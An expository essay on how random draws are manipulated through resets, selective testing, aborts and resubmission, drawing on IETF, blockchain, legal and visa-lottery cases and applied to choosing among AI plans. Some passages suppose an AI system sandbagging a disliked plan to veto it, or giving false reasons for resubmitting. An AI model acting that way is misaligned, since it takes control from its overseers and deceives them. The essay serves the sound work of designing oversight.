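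Phillip Hallam-Baker worried more about the precedent. In his view, the process was credible only because its administrators could not control it, and a power to redo the draw would let them block a member they disliked. Henrik Levkowetz described on the IETF mailing list how a chair could do this by including some ineligible people in the draw, waiting for the result, and declaring a reset only if the result was unwelcome. John Klensin wrote on the same list that a second draw is unbiased if someone decides to hold it before seeing the first result, but not if they decide afterward.

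Each volunteer had a 14.5% chance of one of the ten seats, but a chair who could order one reset at will could raise a friend's chance to about 27% or cut an opponent's to about 2%. John Leslie warned in the IETF mailing list's *NomCom 2006/07* (2006) that even an honest chair would come under suspicion. He added that the people already selected might have spent money or changed their plans to serve.

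The ineligible name did not justify a reset, because Lange could have handled it by the method St Johns described. The late list was a more serious fault, and nothing Lange did after the draw could fully repair it. Hallam-Baker came close to this conclusion a week later in the IETF mailing list's *Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006), where he found none of the options fully satisfactory. Deleting the name would let whoever compiled the list choose between two outcomes, and rerunning the draw would give that person a second try.

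Eastlake preferred to postpone the draw when the list is late. Nobody could know the share volumes before 15 August, so a later date would not have favoured anyone. By the evening of 31 August, even undoing the reset had become suspect, because it would have meant choosing between two known committees. Hutzelman argued on the IETF mailing list that Lange's decision should stand partly for this reason.

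### Freezing the numbers and striking entries

The IETF already had guidance for an ineligible name. RFC 3797, which Eastlake had published two years earlier, recommends the following:

1. Include every entry whose eligibility is uncertain.
2. Do not change the numbering once the list is public.
3. If the draw selects an ineligible entry, strike it and take the next one in the random order.

Each doubtful entry can then affect at most one selection, whereas deleting it could change every selection. Inserting a forgotten name is worse, because someone also has to decide where in the list it goes.

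The 2015 draw followed this approach. Its chair, Harald Alvestrand, learned after posting the final list that one volunteer was ineligible. According to the IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015), he did not adjust the numbers, so the first division still used all 183 entries. The draw never picked the ineligible volunteer, and the mistake did not affect the result.

Alvestrand also announced a "re-run" that year, after one of the selected volunteers turned out to be unable to serve. But according to the IETF's announcement, he used the same algorithm and seeds, so the calculation gave the same ten names as before, plus an eleventh, St Johns.

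The rules for strikes have to be exact, because a different reading can change who is selected. The original 2019 results counted the employers of the committee's chair and the previous chair towards the limit of two members per employer. The chair corrected this after the draw in the IETF's *Updated Nomcom 2019-2020* (2019). The next year's announcement, the IETF's *Nomcom 2020-2021* (2020), shows how to report a strike so that outsiders can check it. It names a Cisco employee who came tenth in the random order and gives the reason for passing him over: two Cisco employees had already been selected.

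Hutzelman suggested going further by always drawing from the original list and rejecting ineligible entries only afterwards. Nobody would then have to settle disputes about eligibility before the draw. This could also help with AI plans whose safety proofs take a long time. A plan could go on the list before its proof is finished, provided the operator strikes it if it is drawn and the proof fails.

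### When strikes become a veto

Suppose the seed puts the eight plans in the random order 8, 3, 6, 1, 5, 2, 7, 4. If plan 8 turns out to be unsafe, plan 3 replaces it. If plan 2 is also unsafe, plan 3 is still the replacement because it comes before plan 2 in the order.

This keeps the draw fair among the safe plans. The seed determines the order regardless of which plans are unsafe, so each safe plan is equally likely to come first among the safe ones. If two of the eight plans are unsafe, each of the remaining six has a one-in-six chance of being chosen. In a weighted draw, the safe plans keep their relative weights.

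The replacement has to come from the random order. If the rule took the next number on the list, the plan listed after an unsafe one would have two chances in eight of being chosen. A proposer could exploit this by placing its favourite directly after a plan that is certain to fail.

Strikes also stop being fair if the operator tests only unwelcome results. Suppose a new and stricter test would reject each plan with probability f, independently of the others. The operator applies it to every drawn plan except the favourite. If k other plans come before the favourite, all of them must fail for the favourite to win, which happens with probability f^k. The favourite is equally likely to have any number of plans from 0 to 7 ahead of it, so its chance of winning is

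(1 + f + f² + … + f⁷) / 8.

If the operator also tests the favourite, this chance is multiplied by 1 − f, the probability that the favourite passes, and becomes (1 − f⁸)/8. The difference is large when the test is strict:

| Share of plans the test rejects | Favourite's chance if every drawn plan is tested | Favourite's chance if it alone is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 17.9% |
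| 50% | 12.5% | 24.9% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 52.0% |

The operator can bias the result without falsifying any tests, by not testing the favourite. Every rejected plan really does fail, and the published reasons are true. A checker will notice the missing test only if the record has to include one.

The operator can avoid this bias by testing all eight plans. It can also save work by testing them in their random order until one passes, as long as it never skips the test. Both methods select the same plan. If half of all plans fail, the second method needs about two tests on average instead of eight.

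### A drawn plan that turns out to be unsafe

The simplest case is a plan whose certificate is invalid under the recorded specification. The operator removes the plan, publishes the error and takes the next plan in the random order. The specification was final before the draw, so the result of the draw did not affect whether the plan met it.

A proposer might deliberately include a plan with a hidden flaw and reveal the flaw only when useful. Frozen numbering leaves little to gain from this. The flawed plan drops out if the draw selects it, so each of the other seven has a 14.3% chance, the same as if the flawed plan had never been listed. If discovering an unsafe plan instead led to a new draw among the remaining seven, the proposer could reveal the flaw whenever its favourite lost, raising the favourite's chance to 25%.

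If the verifier is faulty, other plans on the list may have passed by mistake. The operator then has to run the repaired verifier on all of them, or at least on each plan in the random order until one passes. The repair can still allow manipulation. For example, a longer time limit might let the verifier finish the proof for one plan but not for another. It is safer to require evidence that anyone can check without trusting the repaired program, such as a sequence of steps in the recorded world model that breaks a rule.

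The fault may also have rejected good plans, which are like a volunteer whose name is missing from the list. Striking other plans doesn't put them back in the set, and adding them after the draw would change the result.

The hardest case is a harmful plan that meets every rule because the specification is incomplete, like the robot's plan that spills hot coffee on a guest. Nobody should carry out such a plan just because it won a fair draw. But whoever writes the missing rule already knows the random order, and can word the rule so that it also excludes the next two plans and allows the fourth. Applying the rule to all eight plans does not prevent this, because the writer chose its wording after the draw. The operator should discard the result, correct the specification, check the plans again and use a new seed.

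### When to void the whole draw

A faulty entry can be dropped without affecting the others, but an omission can't be fixed that way. St Johns therefore accepted that a chair could void a draw for an egregious error, such as wrongly leaving a volunteer off the list. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) makes the same distinction. Ineligible people stay on the list, and the chair skips them if necessary. If a missing volunteer makes a valid claim after the first seeds are public, the chair must choose new seeds.

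Eastlake's 2024 draft is stricter. It requires the administrator to reject any claim that arrives after the deadline, even if the delay was not the volunteer's fault. This may be unfair to the volunteer, but it prevents anyone who knows about an omission from gaining by waiting for the result before reporting it.

The stricter rule suits AI plans better. A proposer can create a valid claim whenever it wants by arranging for one good plan to be left out, and an omitted plan can usually enter the next decision. An exception makes sense if the verifier wrongly rejected a large share of the plans, because the draw then covered only an arbitrary part of the intended set.

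The operator should also void the draw if it cannot prove that the record existed before the seed was public, or if someone learned the seed before the freeze deadline. These faults make the result unreliable whichever plan won, so the operator need not consider the winner when deciding whether to void. The record can list such grounds for voiding the draw in advance and specify how to choose the new beacon round.

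Ned Freed wanted the IETF to rule out any redraw once a person with discretion had seen the result. Eastlake replied that no rule could remove discretion from every part of the process. In a plan draw, the remaining decisions should at least go to someone with no stake in which plan wins.

### Stake snapshots

Proof-of-stake blockchains such as Ethereum assign tasks by a lottery weighted by stake, and they have a similar problem because the stakes change constantly. In a common version of the lottery, each account uses a secret key to compute a random-looking number from the seed and the task, and wins if the number is high enough for its stake.

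An owner who knows the seed can create many accounts, find one with a winning number and move their whole stake there. If an account holding that stake has a 1% chance of winning a task, the chance that at least one of 100 accounts would win with it is about 63%. The owner does not need to influence the seed, and every transfer is valid.

Alpos, Cachin and colleagues describe the usual remedy in *Practical Large-Scale Proof-of-Stake Asynchronous Total-Order Broadcast*. The lottery uses a snapshot of everyone's stake from the last moment before anyone could predict the seed. Owners can still move their money, but the transfers count only in later lotteries.

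An owner who sells everything after the snapshot can still win a task, just as an ineligible volunteer keeps a number on the IETF's list. A frozen list of plans has the same drawback, because a plan may become outdated between the freeze deadline and the draw, and its improved version has to wait for the next decision.

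## Withholding the set or abandoning the result

An operator can leave the commitment record untouched and still avoid an unwelcome result by not completing the draw. Cryptographers call this a selective abort: someone learns the result and stops the process only if they dislike it. A participant who withholds a number while others are producing a seed is one example. The operator of a plan draw has three ways to do it once the seed is public:

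- Refuse to open a sealed candidate set. Outsiders can work out that position 5 won, but they never find out what plan 5 was.
- Hide the draw. If the operator registered the record quietly, it can say nothing about a bad result, and nobody knows that there is anything to ask for.
- Decline to carry out the drawn plan. Everyone knows which plan won, and the operator reports that it can't be done.

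The operator's gain depends on the rule for incomplete draws. If the rule calls for a new draw, all three acts give the operator another chance, just as withholding a number does. If the rule calls for a default, such as leaving everything as it is, the favourite is no more likely to win, but the operator can compare each drawn plan with the default and take whichever it prefers.

Suppose the eight plans are worth 1 to 8 points to the operator, and it abandons a draw whenever that pays:

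| What follows an incomplete draw | Average value to the operator |
|---|---|
| The operator has to complete every draw | 4.5 |
| One new draw | 5.5 |
| Up to two new draws | 6.06 |
| A default worth 0 points | 4.5 |
| A default worth 2 points | 4.63 |
| A default worth 5 points | 5.75 |
| A default worth 8 points | 8 |

If the operator is allowed one new draw, it keeps any plan worth 5 points or more and rejects the rest. A default worth 5 points is even better for the operator, because rejecting a plan then gives it a certain 5 points instead of an average of 4.5. If the default is as good as its favourite plan, the operator can always get an equally good outcome. A default therefore protects the draw only if the operator prefers almost any plan on the list to the default.

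### A buyer who cancelled unwelcome results

In May 2021 a buyer made money this way in a sale of Meebits, digital collectibles recorded on the Ethereum blockchain. Each purchase produced a Meebit with a random number, and some numbers were rare and valuable. According to *Analysis of the Meebits exploit*, the buyer had a list of the rare numbers and cancelled every purchase that would have produced a common one. The buyer got one rare Meebit before the sale was paused, and sold it for 200 ether, Ethereum's currency.

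The trick worked because an Ethereum transaction takes effect either completely or not at all. A program can make a purchase, check the number it received and then undo the purchase by cancelling the whole transaction.

The survey *SoK: On the Security of Non-Fungible Tokens* (2023) confirms that the sale used a flawed formula for its random numbers, based on values anyone on the network can see, such as the time. But a better formula would not have stopped the cancellations. *Demystifying Random Number in Ethereum Smart Contract* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2023) describes the same attack on a lottery whose numbers nobody can predict or influence. A ticket costs 1 ether and has a one in ten chance of paying 9, so an ordinary player loses 0.1 ether per ticket on average. A player who cancels every losing ticket pays only for the winners and makes 8 ether on each, minus processing fees. Qian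 and colleagues detected many such attacks in real Ethereum transactions.

*Understanding the Meebits Exploit* recommends splitting the purchase into two transactions. The buyer's request becomes final in the first, and the random number arrives in the second, so the buyer can't withdraw after seeing the number. The author works on Chainlink, which offers a service of this kind, but the principle doesn't depend on the supplier. In a plan draw, the freeze deadline makes the record final before the seed appears, but the operator still has to open the record and carry out the result.

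### A seal that nobody opens

A commitment cannot force an organisation to reveal what it committed to. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article on the oversight of automated decisions, point out that an organisation can publish a commitment that it could never open, or destroy or withhold the information needed to open a valid one. Everyone will see that the commitment remains unopened, but nobody can tell whether it contained nonsense or something embarrassing.

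Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might punish the organisation and assume the worst about the missing file. Similarly, if a party deliberately lets electronic records disappear, a US court may presume that they were unfavourable to that party.

In a lawsuit, this presumption tells the court how to treat the missing evidence. The answer is less obvious in a plan draw, because nobody can carry out a plan they cannot read. The rules can still presume that the operator could have opened the set and disliked the result. The draw then counts as a failure, and the operator doesn't get another. Unlike the US rule, this presumption should not depend on intent, because an operator can always blame a broken disk and outsiders cannot disprove it.

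The presumption that an operator withheld an unopened set on purpose will sometimes be unfair, but probably not often. Suppose that one operator in ten is dishonest and withholds the set whenever its favourite plan loses, which happens in 90% of draws. Suppose also that honest operators lose the file in 1% of draws. About 91% of unopened sets then come from dishonest operators. Honest operators can protect themselves by keeping copies of the file.

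Kroll and colleagues prefer to avoid the situation with zero-knowledge proofs. Their example is the US diversity visa lottery, which selects 50,000 immigrants a year. The State Department would publish commitments to its software and to the applications, and then prove, without disclosing the applications, that running the software on them produces the announced result. The operator of a plan draw could similarly prove, before the freeze deadline, that its sealed file contains eight plans with valid certificates. This would rule out a sealed file with meaningless contents, but the operator could still refuse to open it later.

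### Opening the set without the operator

Publishing the full list of plans before the draw is safer, because no one then needs the operator's cooperation to reveal it later. This works only for plans that don't have to stay secret.

Blockchain research offers several alternatives for sealed sets. Some blockchains use a secret lottery to choose who adds the next block, so that attackers don't know whom to target. But a winner who stays silent remains anonymous and escapes blame. *Accountable Secret Leader Election* (Christ, Choi et al., 2024) proposes three ways to expose such winners, all of which could be adapted to sealed plans.

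One remedy is to give a committee the means to reconstruct the secret. Most of the committee must be honest, because a dishonest majority could reconstruct it early. Another remedy is to make participants reveal their past results before they can claim a new win or withdraw their deposit. An operator would then have to reveal all its earlier sets before entering another draw, but this would not deter an operator that needs only one draw and can afford to lose its deposit.

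The remaining method is a timed commitment, which anyone can force open with a long calculation, but it is hard to predict how long that calculation will take. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) reports that two solutions appeared in 2019, fifteen years early. One had taken 3.5 years on an ordinary processor and the other two months on specialised hardware, about 21 times faster. At that ratio, specialised hardware would open a lock meant to last a day on an ordinary processor in about 70 minutes.

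Opening the locked plans early threatens their secrecy more than the fairness of the draw, because the operator already knows its own plans and cannot change them after the freeze deadline. But if several proposers submit sealed plans to the same draw, the plans must stay locked until the deadline so that no proposer can read a rival's plans and adapt its own.

**Locking the set to a beacon round.** Gailly and colleagues use the drand beacon in place of a long calculation. Their system, tlock, encrypts a file so that nobody else can read it until the beacon publishes the value for a chosen future round. Anyone can then decrypt it, and the person who encrypted it cannot prevent this.

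The beacon's nodes jointly hold a secret number s, which no single node knows. Their public key is P = sG, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. In round ρ the nodes publish the signature π = sH(ρ), where H(ρ) is a point computed from the round number. The encryption relies on a pairing, a function e of two points with the property that e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab). In simplified form, it works as follows:

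1. The operator picks a random number u, publishes uG and encrypts the file with a key derived from e(P, H(ρ))^u. The round number and the public key are already known, so the operator can do this long before the round.
2. When the beacon publishes π, anyone can compute e(uG, π). This equals e(G, H(ρ))^(us), which is the same as e(P, H(ρ))^u, and so yields the key.

The beacon's nodes need no information about the file, and a round's single signature unlocks every file locked to that round. In March 2023, drand (2023) announced that an audited version worked with its main network.

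A plan draw can use the same round for the lock and for the seed. The signature that unlocks the set then also determines the winner, so everyone can learn the plans and the result together. The operator could still lock up nonsense instead of real plans, but it must do so before anyone knows the seed, so it cannot make the failure depend on which plan wins. This works only if outsiders hold the encrypted file itself before the draw, because if they have only its hash, the operator can withhold the file.

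The lock depends on the beacon. If enough of its nodes collude, they can read the plans early. If the beacon stops, the set stays locked, but the operator still cannot choose the plan because the seed is missing too. Gailly and colleagues reported that the network had run without interruption since 2020.

With tlock, the losing plans become public along with the winner. To avoid this, the operator can first encrypt the plans for a trusted inspector and then lock the encrypted plans with tlock. When the lock opens, only the inspector can read the plans, so outsiders have to trust the inspector's account of them.

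| Method | Who can open the set | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | It is already open | The plans can be public before the draw |
| Committee | Enough of its members | Most members are honest and available |
| Timed commitment | Anyone willing to run the calculation | Nobody can shorten the calculation much, and somebody runs it |
| tlock | Anyone, after the chosen round | Too few nodes collude to unlock it early, and the beacon keeps running |

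### Draws that nobody hears about

Forced opening helps only if outsiders know that a sealed set exists. In NoCherry, the sampling protocol with several registration servers, the data holder can work out the result as soon as the beacon publishes the deciding value, but the checker may not learn of the draw until the data holder forwards the servers' receipts. Karamuk and colleagues describe how a data holder could exploit this gap by abandoning an unwelcome result, blaming a server that did not respond, and registering again under a new name. The excuse is plausible because some of their test runs failed to obtain all three receipts.

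Their solution is for the checker to ask the servers directly. The checker and the data holder agree on a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one commitment under each name. After the deciding round, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. The checker asks every required server what the data holder registered under the agreed name.
2. If a server returns a commitment with that name and the data holder's valid signature, the audit has to use that commitment. The audit fails unless the data holder supplies every required receipt and all the selected items.
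3. If the servers return two different commitments under the name, the audit also fails.
4. The data holder may use a new name only if every required server answers and none of them lists the old one.

One honest server is enough to expose an abandoned draw. No draw can be completed without that server's receipt, so it will have a record of every commitment that could have produced a valid result. The data holder signs each commitment, so a malicious server cannot forge one in the data holder's name. The checker has to request these records before the servers delete their old commitments.

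The drawback is that a genuine breakdown at one server also causes the draw to fail the audit, since the checker cannot tell it from a faked one. Adding servers makes collusion harder but makes these failures more frequent. If each server independently breaks down in 2% of draws, a draw that requires three servers fails about 6% of the time, and one that requires ten fails about 18% of the time.

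A failed audit leaves the data holder without the proof it wanted. After a failed plan draw, however, somebody still has to decide what to do, and the default may suit the operator. A colluding server could cause such a failure, because NoCherry's servers sign their receipts only after the result is known. The server could withhold its receipt whenever the operator dislikes the winning plan, and the operator would not appear to have rejected it. To prevent this, every server could confirm the registration before the beacon value is due, so that withholding a receipt later would not cancel the draw. The signed pre-registration object that Karamuk and colleagues list as future work might serve this purpose.

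### Handing the seat to a known successor

At the IETF, people abandon results openly. When a selected volunteer declines to serve, the successor is known if the seat goes to the next person in the published order.

The fresh randomness that Eastlake proposes for such cases comes from a hash chain, a series of values in which each is the hash of the one before:

1. Before announcing the lotteries that will supply the seed, the administrator picks a secret random number and hashes it about 20 times in succession.
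2. The administrator publishes only the last hash, together with the list of lotteries.
3. After a refusal, the administrator publishes the hash just before it. Anyone can hash this value once and check that it gives the one already published.
4. The program combines the new value with the lottery results and draws from the remaining volunteers. Another refusal calls for the next value back.

Nobody can compute the earlier hashes from the published one. The administrator chose the secret number before the lotteries, so the administrator cannot use it to steer the replacement draws.

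The 2022/23 selection, which had 267 volunteers, shows how often this might be needed. One of the first ten did not confirm in time, the eleventh declined, the twelfth was ineligible because two people with the same sponsor already had seats, and the thirteenth declined. The fourteenth accepted. Under Eastlake's proposal, filling that one seat would have taken three replacement draws, and he advises allowing time for at least five.

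In Eastlake's 2023 draft, a refusal always led to a replacement draw. The 2024 version leaves the choice to the administrator, who must announce it in advance, and notes that people disagree about whether a known successor is a problem. Another weakness of the method is that the administrator, who knows the whole chain, can work out the successor once the lottery results are public and tell a friend whether declining would help. A later beacon round would be better for AI plans, because nobody knows its value when the operator declines.

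Drawing a replacement at random reduces the benefit of declining but does not remove it. Suppose again that the eight plans are worth 1 to 8 points to the operator, and that it may decline once. If the next plan in a public order replaces the declined one, the operator can choose the better of two known plans and gets 6 points on average. If the replacement is drawn at random from the other seven, the operator averages 5.64 points, still well above the 4.5 it would average without the right to decline. A volunteer who declines gives up their own seat, whereas an operator gives up only a plan it dislikes. It is therefore more important to control who can reject a plan and on what grounds.

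### When a drawn plan is reported infeasible

Sometimes the operator cannot carry out the drawn plan. It can prevent many such cases by testing every plan before the freeze deadline and starting work soon after the draw. Then only changes since the deadline are valid grounds for rejecting a plan. The record should list these grounds in terms that outsiders can check, for example that a named machine is out of service. "Too expensive" is too vague, because an operator could say it about almost any plan.

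Anyone should be able to report a problem, including the AI system that carries out the plan, which will often notice it first. The report should identify the step that fails and give evidence. The record should name an independent person or body, not the proposer, the operator or the AI system, to decide by a fixed deadline whether the report is valid.

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a step can't be done if the same AI system proposed the plans and has to carry them out. The system could try half-heartedly whenever it dislikes the drawn plan, which would give it a veto. The independent body should inspect the obstacle itself or have someone else attempt the step.

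The consequences could then be as follows:

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The plan breaks a recorded rule, and nobody could have caused this after the draw | Strike it and take the next plan in the random order |
| The independent body confirms an obstacle that the operator or the AI system could have caused | Hold one fresh draw among the remaining plans, using a later beacon round |
| The operator refuses, misses the deadline or cannot support its report | Apply the default |
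| The plan becomes dangerous while the system is carrying it out | Stop immediately and apply the default |

The fresh draw must use a beacon round that comes after the independent body publishes its decision. The rejected plan should stay out even if the obstacle disappears, just as Eastlake's proposal bars people who declined from returning in a later round. If the replacement also fails, the default applies.

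Whoever is responsible for safety should be able to halt a dangerous plan at once, without waiting for a ruling, but should not be able to choose what comes next. Otherwise, someone could easily get another draw by raising a false alarm.

An operator might also carry out only the part of a plan that it wants. If the plan is to buy a powerful computer and then use it to redesign a factory, the operator could buy the computer and report that the redesign is impossible. Abandoning a plan partway should therefore lead to the default, and the record should specify which completed steps the operator must reverse.

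The default must be safe without giving the operator what it wanted. An operator that wants a delay benefits if the default is to do nothing, even though that often looks safe. In that case, the record could assign the decision to people with no stake in it.

Publishing every report of infeasibility would make repeated abuse easier to notice. If 5% of plans are normally infeasible, 40 draws should produce about two reports. Ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 40,000 such series. But a single refusal in an important draw would not stand out in these figures.

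## Submitting again until the draw is favourable

An operator who has to open every set and carry out every drawn plan can still start again with a new candidate set, either in parallel or serially. In a parallel attempt, the operator registers many records for the same decision before the seed appears, then shows only the one whose result it likes. In a serial attempt, it registers one record, waits for the seed, and registers another if it dislikes the result.

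For the same number of draws k, parallel and serial submission give the favoured plan the same chance of winning at least once, 1 − (1 − p)^k. With eight plans and ten draws, that is 73.7%. A parallel operator has to register all ten records, but a serial operator can stop as soon as the favourite wins and needs only about 5.9 records on average. Serial attempts take longer, but a fast beacon keeps the delay small. In the NoCherry tests with clock-based anchors, Karamuk and colleagues measured a median wait of 4.2 seconds for a receipt, so ten attempts in a row would usually take less than a minute.

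Tying the seed to the record and proving when the operator registered the record don't prevent either method, because every attempt is valid on its own. If an operator registers ten records in time and shows a checker only the seventh, the checker will find nothing wrong with it and can't detect the cheating without knowing about the other nine.

### Hiding ten bad items among a thousand

Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much hidden attempts help someone who has to disclose a random sample of private data. Suppose a data holder has 1,000 test questions, ten of them flawed, and must disclose 100. Each flawed question has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample, so even if the data holder is honest about the draw, the probability that all ten stay out is about 0.9^10, or 0.35.

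Now suppose it secretly makes five different commitments to the same data and presents only the best result. It fails only if all five samples contain a flawed question. Its chance of escape is therefore

1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 0.88.

Five attempts help much less if fifty questions are flawed, raising the chance of escape only from 0.45% to 2.2%. But extra commitments take almost no effort, and about 150 of them would give the data holder an even chance of escape. A plan draw is easier to manipulate, because a favoured plan among eight has a one-in-eight chance of being picked in a single draw.

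Heavier penalties are a poor substitute for limiting the number of attempts. Suppose the data holder has one bad item, gains money if it stays hidden and pays a penalty if the sample exposes it. A 10% sample exposes the item one time in ten, so a data holder who cares only about the average result has no reason to cheat if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. With five hidden attempts, the item is exposed only if all five samples include it, which happens once in 100,000 cases. The penalty would then have to be at least 99,999 times the gain. For a gain of $1,000, the necessary penalty rises from $9,000 to almost $100 million.

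### One commitment per name

In NoCherry, an honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, which also limits repeated attempts. Each name consists of the data holder's public key, the title of a series of commitments, and a number within that series. The name stays taken even after the server deletes the commitment's contents.

Suppose a checker requires receipts from three servers, two of which collude with the operator. The colluding servers will sign both record A and record B under the same name, but the honest server will sign only one, so only that record can get all three receipts. If all three servers are honest and the operator sends A to one and B to the other two, neither record gets all three. If the operator instead submits records one after another, each needs a new name, and the checker can find the earlier names by asking the servers, as it does to find abandoned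 draws.

Anyone can generate new signing keys, so an operator could get around this rule by creating ten keys, registering one record under each, and telling the checker after the draw which key to look up. Each name would have exactly one commitment, so the servers' lists for the chosen key would show a single entry. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that a checker who accepts any name or key has no protection. A server can confirm that a key belongs to a particular identity, but not that its owner has no other identities. The system the researchers plan to build will therefore be invitation-only, with each institution running one node.

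Even one key per organisation may not prevent repeat draws. A company could submit a second set of plans through a subsidiary, or get an unfavourable draw for a "factory redesign" in March and submit it again as a "production upgrade" in April. The name should therefore identify the decision, regardless of who submits the plans, and someone other than the operator should assign it.

### What repetition does to a quantilizer

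Repeated draws also weaken the protection against plans whose harm nobody has recognised. The following bound is newly derived from the quantilizer's guarantee and has not been published.

Let b be the total probability that the base distribution gives to harmful plans. A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q, so a single draw is harmful with a probability of at most b/q. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. For k draws, this gives

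P(at least one harmful draw) ≤ k·b/q.

The draws need not be independent. The bound therefore covers serial as well as parallel attempts, as long as every draw uses the same base distribution and the same q. With b = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, it gives the following values:

| Draws | Bound on the chance that any draw is harmful | Single draw with the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Top 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | Top 2% |
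| 10 | 1% | Top 1% |
| 50 | 5% | Top 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | Top 0.01% |

The bound is fairly tight. If 50 independent draws each have a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 4.9%.

Repeated draws can be dangerous even when the operator intends no harm. Suppose the operator makes 50 draws and carries out the winning plan with the highest usefulness score. If one of the winners scores well because of a hole in the specification, it will probably beat the other 49. Choosing by score therefore brings back the search for high scores that the random draw was supposed to prevent. If the operator instead chose one of the 50 winners without looking at them, the risk would remain at 0.1%.

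The same bound applies to 50 separate decisions with one honest draw each. But those decisions give people 50 plans in return for the risk, while an operator who resubmits gets only one. The bound covers only plans that are harmful on their own, not harm from combining plans.

### Changing the order of decisions

An operator can get a similar advantage without registering extra records if several decisions share one seed. Computers often expand a seed into a long stream of random numbers and use them in order. Kroll and colleagues warn that a decision-maker who knows the seed can compute the coming numbers and arrange the decisions to get the outcomes it wants.

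Suppose an operator has three decisions to make today, each among eight plans, and the stream selects positions 5, 8 and 2. The operator cares only about which supplier is chosen, and its favourite is number 8. It makes another decision first, which uses up the 5, and then chooses the supplier. All three numbers come from a fair seed, and the operator uses each once, in order. If it can put the supplier decision anywhere among the three, its favourite has a 33% chance of winning. With ten decisions the chance is 73.7%, the same as with ten separate draws. An operator with too few real decisions could add trivial ones to use up unwelcome numbers.

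Kroll and colleagues recommend fixing the order of the decisions before anyone chooses the seed. They also suggest adding to each decision's seed an identifier that the decision-maker cannot change. The second remedy is more convenient for plan draws because it lets decisions be made in any order. If the seed for the supplier decision is a hash of the beacon value and that decision's assigned name, making the decision second instead of first does not change the winner.

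### Rules for programs that request random numbers

Blockchain developers face the same problem when a program requests a random number from an outside service. Chainlink's *VRF Security Considerations*, a guide for users of one such service, advises against letting anyone cancel or repeat a request. A program that allows this anyway has to prevent every party from discarding unfavourable numbers. An older version explains that the service itself could otherwise withhold an unfavourable number and wait for a new request.

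The guide also says to stop accepting input before requesting the number, which is the same sequence as a freeze deadline followed by a beacon round.

Two of the guide's other warnings also apply to plan draws. If a program makes several requests in quick succession, the answers may arrive in a different order, and the participants who add blocks can influence that order. The program should match each answer to its request by an identification number. Chainlink warns that its service will not try again if the program fails while receiving a number, and suggests storing the number first and doing anything complicated later. A plan draw should likewise save and publish the seed before running the selection program. If the program then crashes, the operator can restart it with the same seed and has no reason to request another.

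Participants who add blocks to a blockchain may be able to get a second draw by rewriting recent blocks, which moves the request into a different block and produces a new random number. They cannot predict the new number, so Chainlink compares this to rolling the dice again. Its remedy is to wait for enough further blocks that rewriting them would cost more than a better result is worth. The right waiting time therefore depends on the value of the decision.

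### New plaintiffs and the same judge

Courts have long dealt with people who want to repeat a draw. Many US federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and trying to get around this is called judge shopping. A plaintiff who dislikes the assigned judge may be able to withdraw the case and file it again, because Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows plaintiffs to drop a case early without the court's permission.

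In April 2022, two teams of lawyers sued Alabama over a new law that made it a felony to give puberty blockers or hormones to transgender minors. One case went to Judge Liles Burke by random assignment on 15 April. That afternoon another judge, who was busy with a long criminal trial, transferred the second case to him. Within two hours, both teams withdrew their cases, nine minutes apart. One team then found new plaintiffs and sued in a neighbouring federal district.

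After an investigation called In re Vague, three federal judges concluded in their *Final Report of Inquiry* (Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock, 2023) that some of the lawyers had deliberately tried to get around the random assignment of judges. Meanwhile, the new case had come back to Burke, who blocked much of the law after three days of hearings. The lawyers had thought their chances with him were "slim to none", according to *Boe v. Marshall* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025). In that order, Burke reprimanded two of the lawyers for judge shopping and removed them from the case. He fined a third $5,000 for misleading the panel.

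Whether the rules forbid what the lawyers did is still in dispute. Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* reports that the three appealed and that seven law professors supported them, arguing that federal law does not prohibit judge shopping and that the order could deter lawyers from taking on unpaid cases. The lawyers also said they had only wanted a randomly assigned judge, which the transferred case did not have. In January 2026, two of them were still asking the appeals court to overturn the sanctions, Law360 reported.

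Abuse is hard to prove when every step may be permissible on its own. Proctor and colleagues took sworn testimony from 39 lawyers about why they had withdrawn the cases. The panel spent six months gathering evidence and eleven months deliberating, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. A similar inquiry into a plan draw would be even harder if an AI system had decided to resubmit, because its stated reasons might not be its real ones.

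A plan draw therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on knowing the motive, and the Alabama case suggests one. The second lawsuit had different plaintiffs and began in a different court, but it challenged the same law and ended up before the same judge, so the lawyers gained nothing by refiling. Similarly, if an operator submits a second set of plans for the same decision, the result of the first draw could stand.

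### The visa lottery that ran twice

A second draw is sometimes justified, such as when an error keeps the first from being random. The US diversity visa lottery for 2012 received more than 19 million entries over thirty days in autumn 2010, and was supposed to randomly select about 100,000 people who could then apply for a visa. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smirnov v. Clinton*, a computer numbered the entries roughly in order of arrival, and a new program was then supposed to put them in random order and select from the top. Because of a programming error, it selected them by their original numbers instead, so 98% of the winners had entered on the first two days.

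The State Department discovered the error through public comments a few days after posting the results in May 2011. By then, 22,316 people had learned they had won. Some had quit their jobs or sold land. The department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) cancelled the results and announced a new draw from the original entries only.

The mistake was avoidable. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), officials had replaced commercial software that had worked for years. The contractor tested only whether the new program selected the right total and respected regional limits, and nobody tested whether the order was random.

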